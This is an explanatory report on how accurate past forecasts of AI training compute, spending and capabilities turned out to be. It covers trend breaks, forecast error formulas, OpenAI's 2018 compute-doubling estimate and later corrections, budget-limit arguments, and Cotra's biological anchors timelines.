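# How far forecasts of AI compute and progress can be trusted when the trends are changing

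## What is being forecast and how a trend can change

AI forecasts estimate how much computing power, money and electricity developers will put into artificial intelligence (AI), and how well the resulting systems will perform. Most start from a steady rate of growth in past data and extend it, often for five or ten years. Several of those trends have since sped up or slowed down, so we can now check how far off the forecasts were.

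Forecasters most often extrapolate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Developers often don't publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, the hours they ran and their speed, though sometimes they can't. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled a sample of 62 AI systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system released in 2026.

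The cost of training has been rising about 3.5× a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases on AI. Analysts count AI chips in equivalents of the H100, an NVIDIA processor. They state electricity either as power, the rate at which a data centre draws it at a given moment, or as energy, the total it uses over a year. Performance is harder to measure. Analysts usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and Epoch AI combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

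Regulators whose rules apply above a threshold of training compute need to know how many models will cross it, and when. Power companies need to know how much capacity to build. The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a developer can build one in about two years. Estimates of when AI will match human workers, usually called AI timelines, often rely on compute forecasts.

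### Growth rates and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. If x₀ is today's value and g is the yearly factor, the value after t years is x₀ × gᵗ. On an ordinary chart this curve hugs the floor and then shoots up, and the eye cannot tell whether the rate has changed. Logarithms solve the problem, because

log x = log x₀ + t × log g,

which is a straight line with slope log g. With base-ten logarithms the slope comes out in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, one OOM being a factor of ten. The doubling time is log 2 divided by log g.

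Training compute for frontier language models, meaning the most compute-intensive models of their time, has grown about 5× a year since 2020. That is 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Analysts estimate such a rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fitting the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Some series need no logarithm. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, so analysts fit the line directly to the scores.

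### Four ways to make a forecast

The simplest forecast is that next year's value will equal this year's. It is a useful baseline even for a quantity that grows fivefold a year, where nobody expects it to be right, because a more complex method is not worth using if it is no more accurate.

Trend extrapolation fits a growth rate to past data and extends it into the future, without needing a theory of why the quantity grows. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count it as a strength that the method is based on observed data. Their main objection is that it assumes the trend will continue unchanged, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

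A forecaster can also project training compute by multiplying the money spent by the computing each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that spending on training rises 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49×. The product is 5.2×, close to the growth rate of training compute itself, though the match is partly luck because the rates cover different periods. Separating the two factors lets a forecaster estimate what would happen if one of them changed. If spending stopped rising, for example, compute would grow at about 1.49× a year, which a forecaster could not work out from a single line fitted to past compute.

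Splitting a trend into parts does not guarantee an accurate forecast, though. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls at a steady rate over time, with Wright's law, in which cost falls with the total number of units ever produced. Only Wright's law includes a cause, yet it came out only slightly ahead, and the errors of the two mostly had the same sign and a similar size. This is probably because production tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, the two rules predict nearly the same costs.

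The remaining method is human judgement, which includes surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets and panels of superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually in geopolitics). People can consider news that does not yet appear in any data series, but their answers also depend on how a question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour, a closely related idea, until 2116.

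### Four changes that look alike

A trend break, which statisticians call a structural break, is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series. In its first year or two, a break is hard to distinguish from several other things, and the four possibilities below call for different forecasts.

The growth rate itself may have changed, which affects every later step. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Growth in the ECI has instead sped up. Its frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem in many written steps before they answer) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

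After a one-off jump, growth resumes at its old rate from a new level. Chip performance per dollar followed this pattern. It grew by an average of 49% a year from 2023, but it was nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A trend line fitted in mid-2024 would have shown almost no growth, while one fitted only to the next stretch would have shown growth well above the average. Because the average yearly change over a window depends only on the first and last values, a tenfold jump anywhere in a six-year window adds a sixth of an OOM to the estimated yearly growth. This inflates a forecast for five years ahead almost sevenfold.

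When a test has a maximum score, gains must shrink as scores approach it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024. Another four years at that pace would bring the score to an impossible 128%. Progress on the test therefore has to slow, whether or not the models keep improving. *Forecasting with breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) treats a structural break as a permanent change in a model's parameters. By that definition, the slowdown is a break for a straight-line forecast, which will need new parameters, but not for an S-shaped curve, which already allows for levelling off.

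Lastly, the way progress is measured may have changed. The evaluator METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate. METR has revised its task set, and Costa compared the seven systems with scores on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, one doubling under the old version corresponded to about 1.21 doublings under the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A trend that doubled every six months on the old version would therefore double about every five on the new, with no change in any model. This estimate rests on only seven systems, and the interval barely excludes 1, the value at which both versions would show the same growth rate. But anyone who joins the two series without a correction risks finding an acceleration caused by the revised task set.

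Analysts can test statistically whether a trend has changed. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge which research experiments are worth running, tested for a break at each model's release date that had at least three models on either side. For each date, the researchers fitted one line before and another after, and computed how much better the pair fitted than a single line (the Chow F-statistic). The improvement was largest at 11 December 2025, so they placed the break there. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, had doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months after it. The 95% interval for the new doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months allowing for uncertainty about the break date, and 2.3 to 4.8 months treating the date as known. Both intervals are far below 14 months, so the change in slope looks solid, but the new slope is still uncertain by about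 a factor of three. The best of many candidate dates will show a large improvement even in pure noise, so a break found by searching needs stronger evidence than one tested at a date chosen in advance.

### Why forecasts fail after a shift

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have spent decades studying why economic forecasts sometimes do far worse than the model's fit to past data would suggest. They call this forecast failure.

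Forecasts fail systematically when an average that the model treats as fixed changes, which Clements and Hendry call a location shift. Even a model that described the past perfectly will then keep missing in the same direction, because its forecasts keep returning towards the old average. In 2008, for example, successive forecasts of American growth bent back up towards the old path while output fell. Changes in other parameters mostly make the errors larger without biasing them in one direction. Leaving out a variable that matters does not cause systematic failure if the world carries on as before. The omission adds scatter to the forecasts, but it added the same scatter to the fit, so the stated margin of error stays accurate.

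For an exponential series, the relevant average is the mean yearly change in the logarithm. A new growth rate is a location shift in those yearly changes. If a forecast misses the shift, its error in the level grows every year, even when its error in the growth rate stays small. For example, if the forecast is 0.70 OOM a year and actual growth is 0.60, the predicted level is too high by a factor of about three after five years.

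### The error of a trend that never breaks

Forecasts have some unavoidable error even when the trend does not change, and the size of that error is the baseline for judging any miss. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives this baseline for technology costs. The paper uses a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the series moves each year by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock, and each shock permanently changes the level. If a chip shortage sets the series back by half a year of growth, the series is not expected to make up the loss. The more usual method of fitting a line treats such a setback as temporary and predicts that the series will return to the line.

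Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shock. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it for t years. The error then has two sources:

error = t × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next t shocks.

An average of m independent changes, each with variance K², has variance K²/m. The forecaster multiplies that mistake by t, which multiplies its variance by t² and gives K²t²/m. The t future shocks add tK². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

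variance at horizon t = K²(t + t²/m).

At short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from future shocks. Once the horizon is longer than the history (t greater than m), most of it comes from not knowing the true slope, and the standard error then grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

With six past yearly changes and K = 0.3 OOM, both chosen for illustration, the bracket at five years is 5 + 25/6, or 9.2. The standard error is then 0.3 × √9.2, or about 0.9 OOM, a factor of eight in either direction. At ten years it is 1.55 OOM, a factor of 35. A K of this size is plausible. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also noisier, and extrapolating their two fitted curves to growth of 5× a year gives K values of 0.31 and 0.54 OOM. This is a rough check at best, because that rate is well beyond the technologies in their data.

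In practice the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few points. This multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). When m is 6, that factor is 5/3, and the five-year standard error rises from 0.9 to about 1.2 OOM.

Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. From each possible past date, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast later costs, making 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The cause appears to be that shocks come in runs, so a good year tends to follow a good year. The formula matched the errors at nearly all horizons once it included a parameter for these runs, set at 0.63. In the illustration above, that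 setting raises the standard error to about 1.2 OOM at five years and 2.0 at ten, before allowing for error in estimating K.

This is a good result for such a simple method, with some reservations. The paper uses 0.63 because that value matched the forecast errors; the individual series pointed to about 0.25, which its tests rejected as too low. It also includes only technologies whose cost fell significantly over the whole record. This leaves out 13 series, including nuclear electricity, where an early forecaster might have expected a decline that never came. Leaving them out probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. The data contain some breaks, which the paper does not model separately, but they were not frequent or large enough to spoil the forecasts.

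The most important reservation for AI is that the tests were on costs. Training compute, chip sales and electricity use are amounts people choose to buy, and Farmer and Lafond found in exploratory work that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. They note that a forecast of nuclear power based on production alone would have been far more optimistic in 1980 than in 2015.

### What a break adds

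Even the corrected formula assumes that the process continues as before. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) lists four sources of forecast uncertainty: random error, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the past data will continue. Prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, usually allow only for random error. Farmer and Lafond's formula also allows for uncertainty in the estimated parameters. A break in the trend belongs to the last source, and the forecast error it causes compounds over time.

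| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 98× |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 1,024× |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 3,125× |
| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 7,776× |

Suppose a forecaster extrapolates growth of 5× a year, but growth drops to 2.5× a year on the day of the forecast. After five years, the forecast is 3,125 times the starting level and the actual level is about 98 times the starting level, so the forecast is 32 times too high. If growth instead slows three years after the forecast, the forecast for year five is only four times too high.

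Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by an average of 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. The interval measures uncertainty about that past average, though it is easy to misread as a range for future growth. If growth continued for five years at each end of the interval, the two results would differ by a factor of 7.6, and the outcome after the break is less than a tenth of the lower one.

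The random-walk formula does better here, but only because the illustration assumes large noise. The five-year standard error was 0.9 OOM, so a 95% prediction interval would extend about 1.8 OOM either way and would contain even this 32-fold (1.5 OOM) gap. With K at 0.1 OOM, about the figure for transistor costs, the standard error falls to 0.3 OOM and the same break is five standard errors from the forecast. A smooth history produces a narrow interval, so a break undermines the stated confidence most for the trends that look most reliable.

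One defence is to use only recent data, so that the forecast adapts soon after a shift. This protects against old shifts but can increase the error from a recent one. *SynForecast* (2026) tested three methods on 300 artificial monthly series and on copies that were identical except for one jump in level. A method that repeats last year's values was unaffected unless the jump fell within the last year. A neural network that uses only the latest 18 months was barely affected by older jumps but did much worse after recent ones. A smoothing method that fits the whole history lost a little accuracy when the jump was six or more months old, and it handled a jump exactly six months old far better than the other two.

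Using a shorter window also makes a forecast less precise, and Farmer and Lafond's formula shows by how much. In the earlier illustration, suppose growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year two years before the forecast. A six-year window still contains four fast years, so it overstates growth by 0.2 OOM a year and is too high by 1.0 OOM at year five. Combined with the ordinary error of 0.9 OOM, this makes the typical miss about 1.35 OOM. A two-year window has no such bias, but its ordinary error is 1.25 OOM, so a forecaster who spots the break at once and discards the old data gains almost nothing. If there was no break, the shorter window raises the typical miss from 0.9 to 1.25 OOM. On their technology cost data, Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows kept improving forecasts up to sixteen years, the longest they considered well tested and more than twice the length of any frontier AI series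 since 2020.

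## OpenAI's 2018 estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months

Much of the debate about compute trends goes back to *AI and compute*, a blog post OpenAI published on 16 May 2018. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in it that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is growth of about 11.5× a year, compared with roughly 5× a year since 2020. Soon afterwards Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years. That period ended in mid-2023, so we can check the forecast.

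### How Amodei and Hernandez measured it

OpenAI plotted fifteen systems. The earliest was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind programs from late 2017 that learned board games by playing against themselves. OpenAI included systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second sustained for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations.

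OpenAI counted operations directly for most systems. AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion add-multiply steps per image, and each step is two operations. Training takes about three times as much computation as running the network, and AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times. The total is just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which OpenAI gives as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. When a paper lacked these details, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for five or six days, this method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

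The two methods agree closely here, though Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. That is enough to estimate the doubling time, because the series rises 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings. A threefold error at one end would change the doubling time only from 3.4 months to 3.1 or 3.7.

OpenAI originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes, and later corrected it to 3.4. Over five years, this small correction raises the projected growth from about 145,000× to 205,000×.

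Amodei and Hernandez were more cautious about the future than Brockman. They thought the trend could last several more years, since the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But they also wrote that cost would eventually limit growth, and that past trends could not show how long this one would last. Their history of the period gives another reason to doubt that it would continue. Until 2014 most results used one to eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training. By 2016 large ones used 10 to 100, and new methods then let researchers use many more at once. A field that starts with so few GPUs can multiply its hardware quickly for a few years by catching up with the available supply, but it can't repeat that growth after it has caught up.

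### The argument that money would run out

If compute per run grows faster than its price falls, the cost of a run must rise. The time left before it becomes unaffordable is

years left = log₁₀(largest possible budget ÷ cost today) ÷ (growth of compute − fall in price),

with both rates in OOM a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made this calculation two months after OpenAI's post. A 3.5-month doubling is 1.03 OOM a year. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, or 0.25 to 0.08 OOM a year, so the cost of the largest run was rising by 0.78 to 0.95 OOM a year.

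Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. He set the ceiling for private spending at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. He set the ceiling for US government spending at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak. These ceilings are 3.3 and 4.3 orders of magnitude above $10 million, so the trend could continue for 3.5 to 4.2 years before reaching the private ceiling and 4.5 to 5.5 years before reaching the government one.

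Carey's own estimates are a little longer, at about 3.5 to 4.5 years for companies and 5 to 6 for the government. His footnotes mistakenly subtract the yearly fall in price from the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold, instead of from compute's yearly growth. The error hardly matters, because either way companies would have fallen behind the trend by early 2023 and the government by mid-2024. Much cheaper specialized chips might have added three or four years, so Carey's outer limit was about ten years.

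Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They priced a petaflop/s-day at $450 on chips rented from Google. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would take about a million petaflop/s-days to train, at a cost of $450 million. US GDP, at about $26 trillion by 2026, is nearly 16 doublings above that, which would take four and a half years at 3.4 months each. The cost of one training run would therefore pass US GDP in June 2026. If computing per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027.

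They found that the supply of chips would become a limit at around the same time. By December 2025, training a model on the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and having ten times as many chips would postpone this by only a year. They also doubted that developers could coordinate so many processors. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, and thought it might have broken already.

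Their evidence for a break in the trend was stronger than they acknowledged. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020. But they also reported that GPT-3 used 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, which over 92 months is a doubling every 4.8 months. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, while their trendline predicted 20,000 for that date. A trendline starting from AlphaGo Zero, with the same growth rate, would have predicted about 1.1 million.

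Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* had raised a different objection in early 2019, in response to people who took the fast growth as a sign that very capable AI was near. He argued that if compute had grown faster than anyone realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than anyone realised, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Progress should then slow soon, at a disappointing level. He allowed for one exception, in which some fixed amount of compute is enough for human-level ability and faster growth means reaching that amount sooner.

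Garfinkel was right that the OpenAI data alone could not support the optimistic reading. His expectation about progress was less accurate. Growth in compute did slow at about the time he was writing, but the large gains in language models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came afterwards.

### What later measurements found

GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Alex Lyzhov pointed this out in 2021 and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) then examined 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 6.7.

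They also refitted OpenAI's period with 31 models, about twice as many as OpenAI had used, and got a doubling time of 3.7 months (2.8 to 6.2). So the 2018 measurement holds up as a description of its period. Compute also doubled faster after 2017, every 4.5 months, than over the decade as a whole. Both periods can have faster trends than the full decade because the fitted level dropped between them, from about 10²¹ FLOP at the end of the first line to 5 × 10¹⁹ at the start of the second. The level dropped because the later sample contains many more ordinary models. A trend in "notable" models therefore depends partly on which models the researchers include.

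Sevilla and colleagues preferred to split the data in two. In their account, the training compute of ordinary models kept doubling about every six months, while a separate group of very large, expensive models appeared in late 2015. These used far more compute than the rest, but their compute doubled only every 9.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that it was a weakness to pick the large models by eye and choose a statistical threshold afterwards to match.

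Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) uses 333 compute estimates and a simpler definition than the group had used two years earlier: a model is frontier if it was among the ten largest by compute when it came out. The training compute of these models grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, but growth slowed around 2018 and has been about 4.2× a year since (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). Epoch AI recommends 4× to 5× a year to summarize the trend. On the same data, its earlier definition of large models gives 3.7× a year for the whole period, so the choice of definition changes the rate about as much as the 2018 slowdown did.

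### Two Go programs and the slope

Much of the disagreement comes from AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, both from 2017. AlphaGo Master used roughly twenty times the compute of any earlier system. Both used most of their compute to generate their own training data by simulating games, which is unusual even among large models.

A single high point can change a fitted slope a great deal, depending on its position in time. If one point in a series lies d above the line, and a years after the middle of the period, it changes the fitted slope by

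a × d ÷ (the sum of squared time distances from the middle).

An unusually high data point makes growth look faster if it comes at the end of the period and slower if it comes at the start. In the middle, it doesn't change the slope of the trend line.

Suppose eleven models appear at six-month intervals over five years, and compute grows 4× a year, or 0.60 orders of magnitude (OOM). The squared distances of the release dates from the middle of the period, in years, sum to 27.5. If the last model lies 1.5 OOM (about 30×) above the trend line and the others lie on it, the fitted slope rises by 2.5 × 1.5 ÷ 27.5, or 0.14 OOM a year, and the fitted growth is 5.5× a year. An analyst who starts the next five-year period with that same model gets 2.9×, so growth appears to have almost halved even though the true rate stayed at 4×.

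OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, while the later series for large models had the two AlphaGo programs near the start. This made growth look too fast in OpenAI's series and too slow in the later one. Epoch AI finds growth of 3.3× a year since 2018 with both programs included and 4.2× without them. For record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 7.5 months without the two programs. With them, the doubling time is 8.5 months in their table but a year in their text.

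The outliers do not explain the whole slowdown. When Epoch AI removed them and resampled the remaining data a thousand times, a trend with a bend fitted better than a straight line every time. Epoch AI suggests, but is not confident, that developers first used up a surplus of available computing power and that runs above about 10²² FLOP then required large dedicated clusters. Removing outliers after the fact is also risky. In 2018 AlphaGo Zero looked like the future of the field, and nobody could have known that its compute was exceptional until later models failed to continue the trend.

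### How large the error was

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× | 205,000× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, same period | 3.7 months | 9.5× | 76,000× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× | 1,500× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | 67× |
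| Epoch AI, frontier since 2018, without the two AlphaGo programs | 5.8 months | 4.2× | 1,300× |
| Epoch AI, frontier since 2018, with them | 7.0 months | 3.3× | 390× |

If compute doubles every six months, it grows about 1,000× in five years, so a forecast that assumed doubling every 3.4 months would be 200 times too high. Brockman's forecast was further off. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2017. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from then on, the largest training run would have reached 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the extrapolation is about 4,500 times too high.

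This error comes from both the starting point and the growth rate. A line that grows 4.2× a year and passes through GPT-4 was at about 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero used 19 times as much. Starting from an outlier therefore accounts for a factor of 19, and the growth rate multiplies the error by another 240. A forecaster who had waited for GPT-3 and started there, still with the 3.4-month doubling, would have been only 14 times too high.

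The slower estimate, by contrast, led to a forecast that was too low. The 2022 trend line for large models, which doubled every 9.9 months, ended at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Extending it by 13 months, to March 2023, gives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

The rate of 4× to 5× a year was much more accurate. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test, because the rate was estimated from data that include both models. Estimates using only data from before GPT-3 were 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the frontier. Those rates give 0.8 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a range that contained the outcome but whose top was nearly nine times its bottom.

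### Treating the date of the slowdown as uncertain

Carey, and Lohn and Musser, calculated when growth would have to stop. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022), by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla, instead gave a probability distribution for when the fast growth would end. They assumed that compute would keep doubling about every six months for a while, then slow to the older Moore's law rate of doubling about every 20 months. To estimate when it would slow, they redid Carey's calculation with the six-month doubling time. If the price of compute falls tenfold every twelve years, the cost of a training run would take about eight years to rise from $10 million to $200 billion, compared with four and a half years at the 2018 rate.

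| Scenario | Time for the price of compute to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialized chips | How long fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 5% |

They then simulated 10,000 paths, drawing a new date and new growth rates each time. The median for the largest training run in 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. For 2030 it was 5 × 10²⁸, with a range of 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹.

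The 2025 figure was too low. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts growth since 2020 at 4.8× a year, which from GPT-3 gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2025. That is five times the forecast's median and three times the top of its range. A fivefold error after three years is small for this field, and far smaller than the error of the 2018 trend. But the forecast's range was too narrow. The simulation varied the growth rate and the date of the slowdown, but every path started from the same level and followed a smooth curve, so no single training run could be unusually large. Farmer and Lafond's formula includes such shocks. With twelve years of data and the yearly noise of 0.3 OOM used earlier, it gives a 95% range of about 1.1 OOM either way at three years, which would have contained the outcome.

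Besiroglu and his co-authors called their numbers "projections, not predictions" and did not expect them to be especially accurate. Assuming a six-month doubling time was still a good choice, because the ten-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues had just found for the largest models would have made the 2025 median about five times lower still.

### Where the limit arguments went wrong

Carey, and Lohn and Musser, were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last under any plausible budget. But growth slowed around 2018 for other reasons, years before spending reached its limit. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, less than half of Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and thousands of times below his ceiling for private spending. In 2024, Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year,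 according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). As Carey said himself, his calculation gave an upper bound on how long the trend could last.

The budget limits were also less fixed than they seemed. Carey based his $20 billion limit on what the largest technology companies spent on research in 2017. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported hundreds of billions of dollars a year in capital spending on AI computing. That money pays for far more than single training runs, but the increase shows how quickly spending limits can rise when a technology starts to earn revenue.

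Lohn and Musser's larger mistake was to conclude from the end of the 3.4-month trend that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. They advised policymakers to put talent ahead of computing power. Their dates seemed robust because changing the price of computing or the number of chips moved them by only months, but this was true only at the assumed growth rate, the one input they did not vary. If compute doubles every six months from GPT-3's actual size, at the same price per operation, the cost of a training run passes American GDP in about 2032 instead of 2026. Slower growth could therefore have continued for many years, at 4× to 5× a year.

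Their report also contained a better forecast, made separately from the trend. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200 million. They called this model GPT-4, and the real GPT-4 used about half as much compute. The estimate was partly lucky, since they had assumed the model's size, but their trendline was about 80 times too high for the same date.

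Newer versions of the budget argument include a forecast of growth after spending reaches its limit. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, projects that a frontier training system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and would have to cost $770 billion by 2030 for the trend to continue. If spending stops rising, it projects that growth will fall from 3.55× a year to 1.4×, the rate at which computing gets cheaper. The 2018 and 2022 arguments gave only a date for the limit, but this one also gives a growth rate after it, and both can be checked against later data.

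## The 2020 biological anchors model and its compute assumptions

Carey, and Lohn and Musser, asked when training compute would have to stop growing. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Most people who follow the field now expect an earlier date. Because Cotra forecast each input separately, we can check which of them made her date so late.

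### From four inputs to a date

Cotra compared the compute needed to train a transformative model with the compute a developer could afford. What a developer can afford depends on three things:

effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × gain from algorithmic progress.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If better methods halve the compute a task needs, every FLOP counts as two. While growth is steady, the wait is

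years left = log₁₀(compute required ÷ effective compute now) ÷ (yearly growth of effective compute, in OOM).

The compute required was the hardest input to estimate, since nobody had trained such a model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Her six answers are the biological anchors, which Epoch AI describes in a guide to the report. For the evolution anchor, she estimated all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. For the lifetime anchor, she estimated the computation done by one brain from birth to age 32. The genome anchor describes a model that computes as fast as the brain and has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

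The other three anchors describe a neural network that computes as fast as the brain and has the usual number of parameters for a network of that speed. They differ in the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Cotra measured this in seconds of experience at a human pace. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from there to about 12 days, and the long from there to about 32 years.

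Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double every 2.5 years. Hadshar gives Cotra's reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra thought a company might spend $100 billion on the final training run of a transformative project by 2040, which implies a doubling time of a little over two years. She expected growth to slow as spending approached a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

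Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and assumed that this amount would double every 2.5 years, so a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Doubling every 2.5 years means growing 1.32× a year, so from 2025 effective compute would grow by 1.32 × 1.32 × (1.22 to 1.41), or 2.1× to 2.5× a year.

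| Anchor | Median compute required (FLOP) | Weight | Years from 2025 at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 13.6 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 16.1 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 19.8 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 26.1 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 36.2 |

The values in the last column come from applying the formula above to each median, starting from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This calculation leaves out Cotra's ceilings on spending, price and algorithmic gains, which make her dates later. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. From the combined full distributions, she estimated a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

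### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

Two years later Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of a remote scientist, but now thought it would only need to automate most AI research, because the faster research would soon produce the more capable model. If human researchers needed ten more years to build that model and AI made them ten times faster, they would need one year. She also thought a model could automate this research without learning new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the short horizon more plausible and lowered the compute required.

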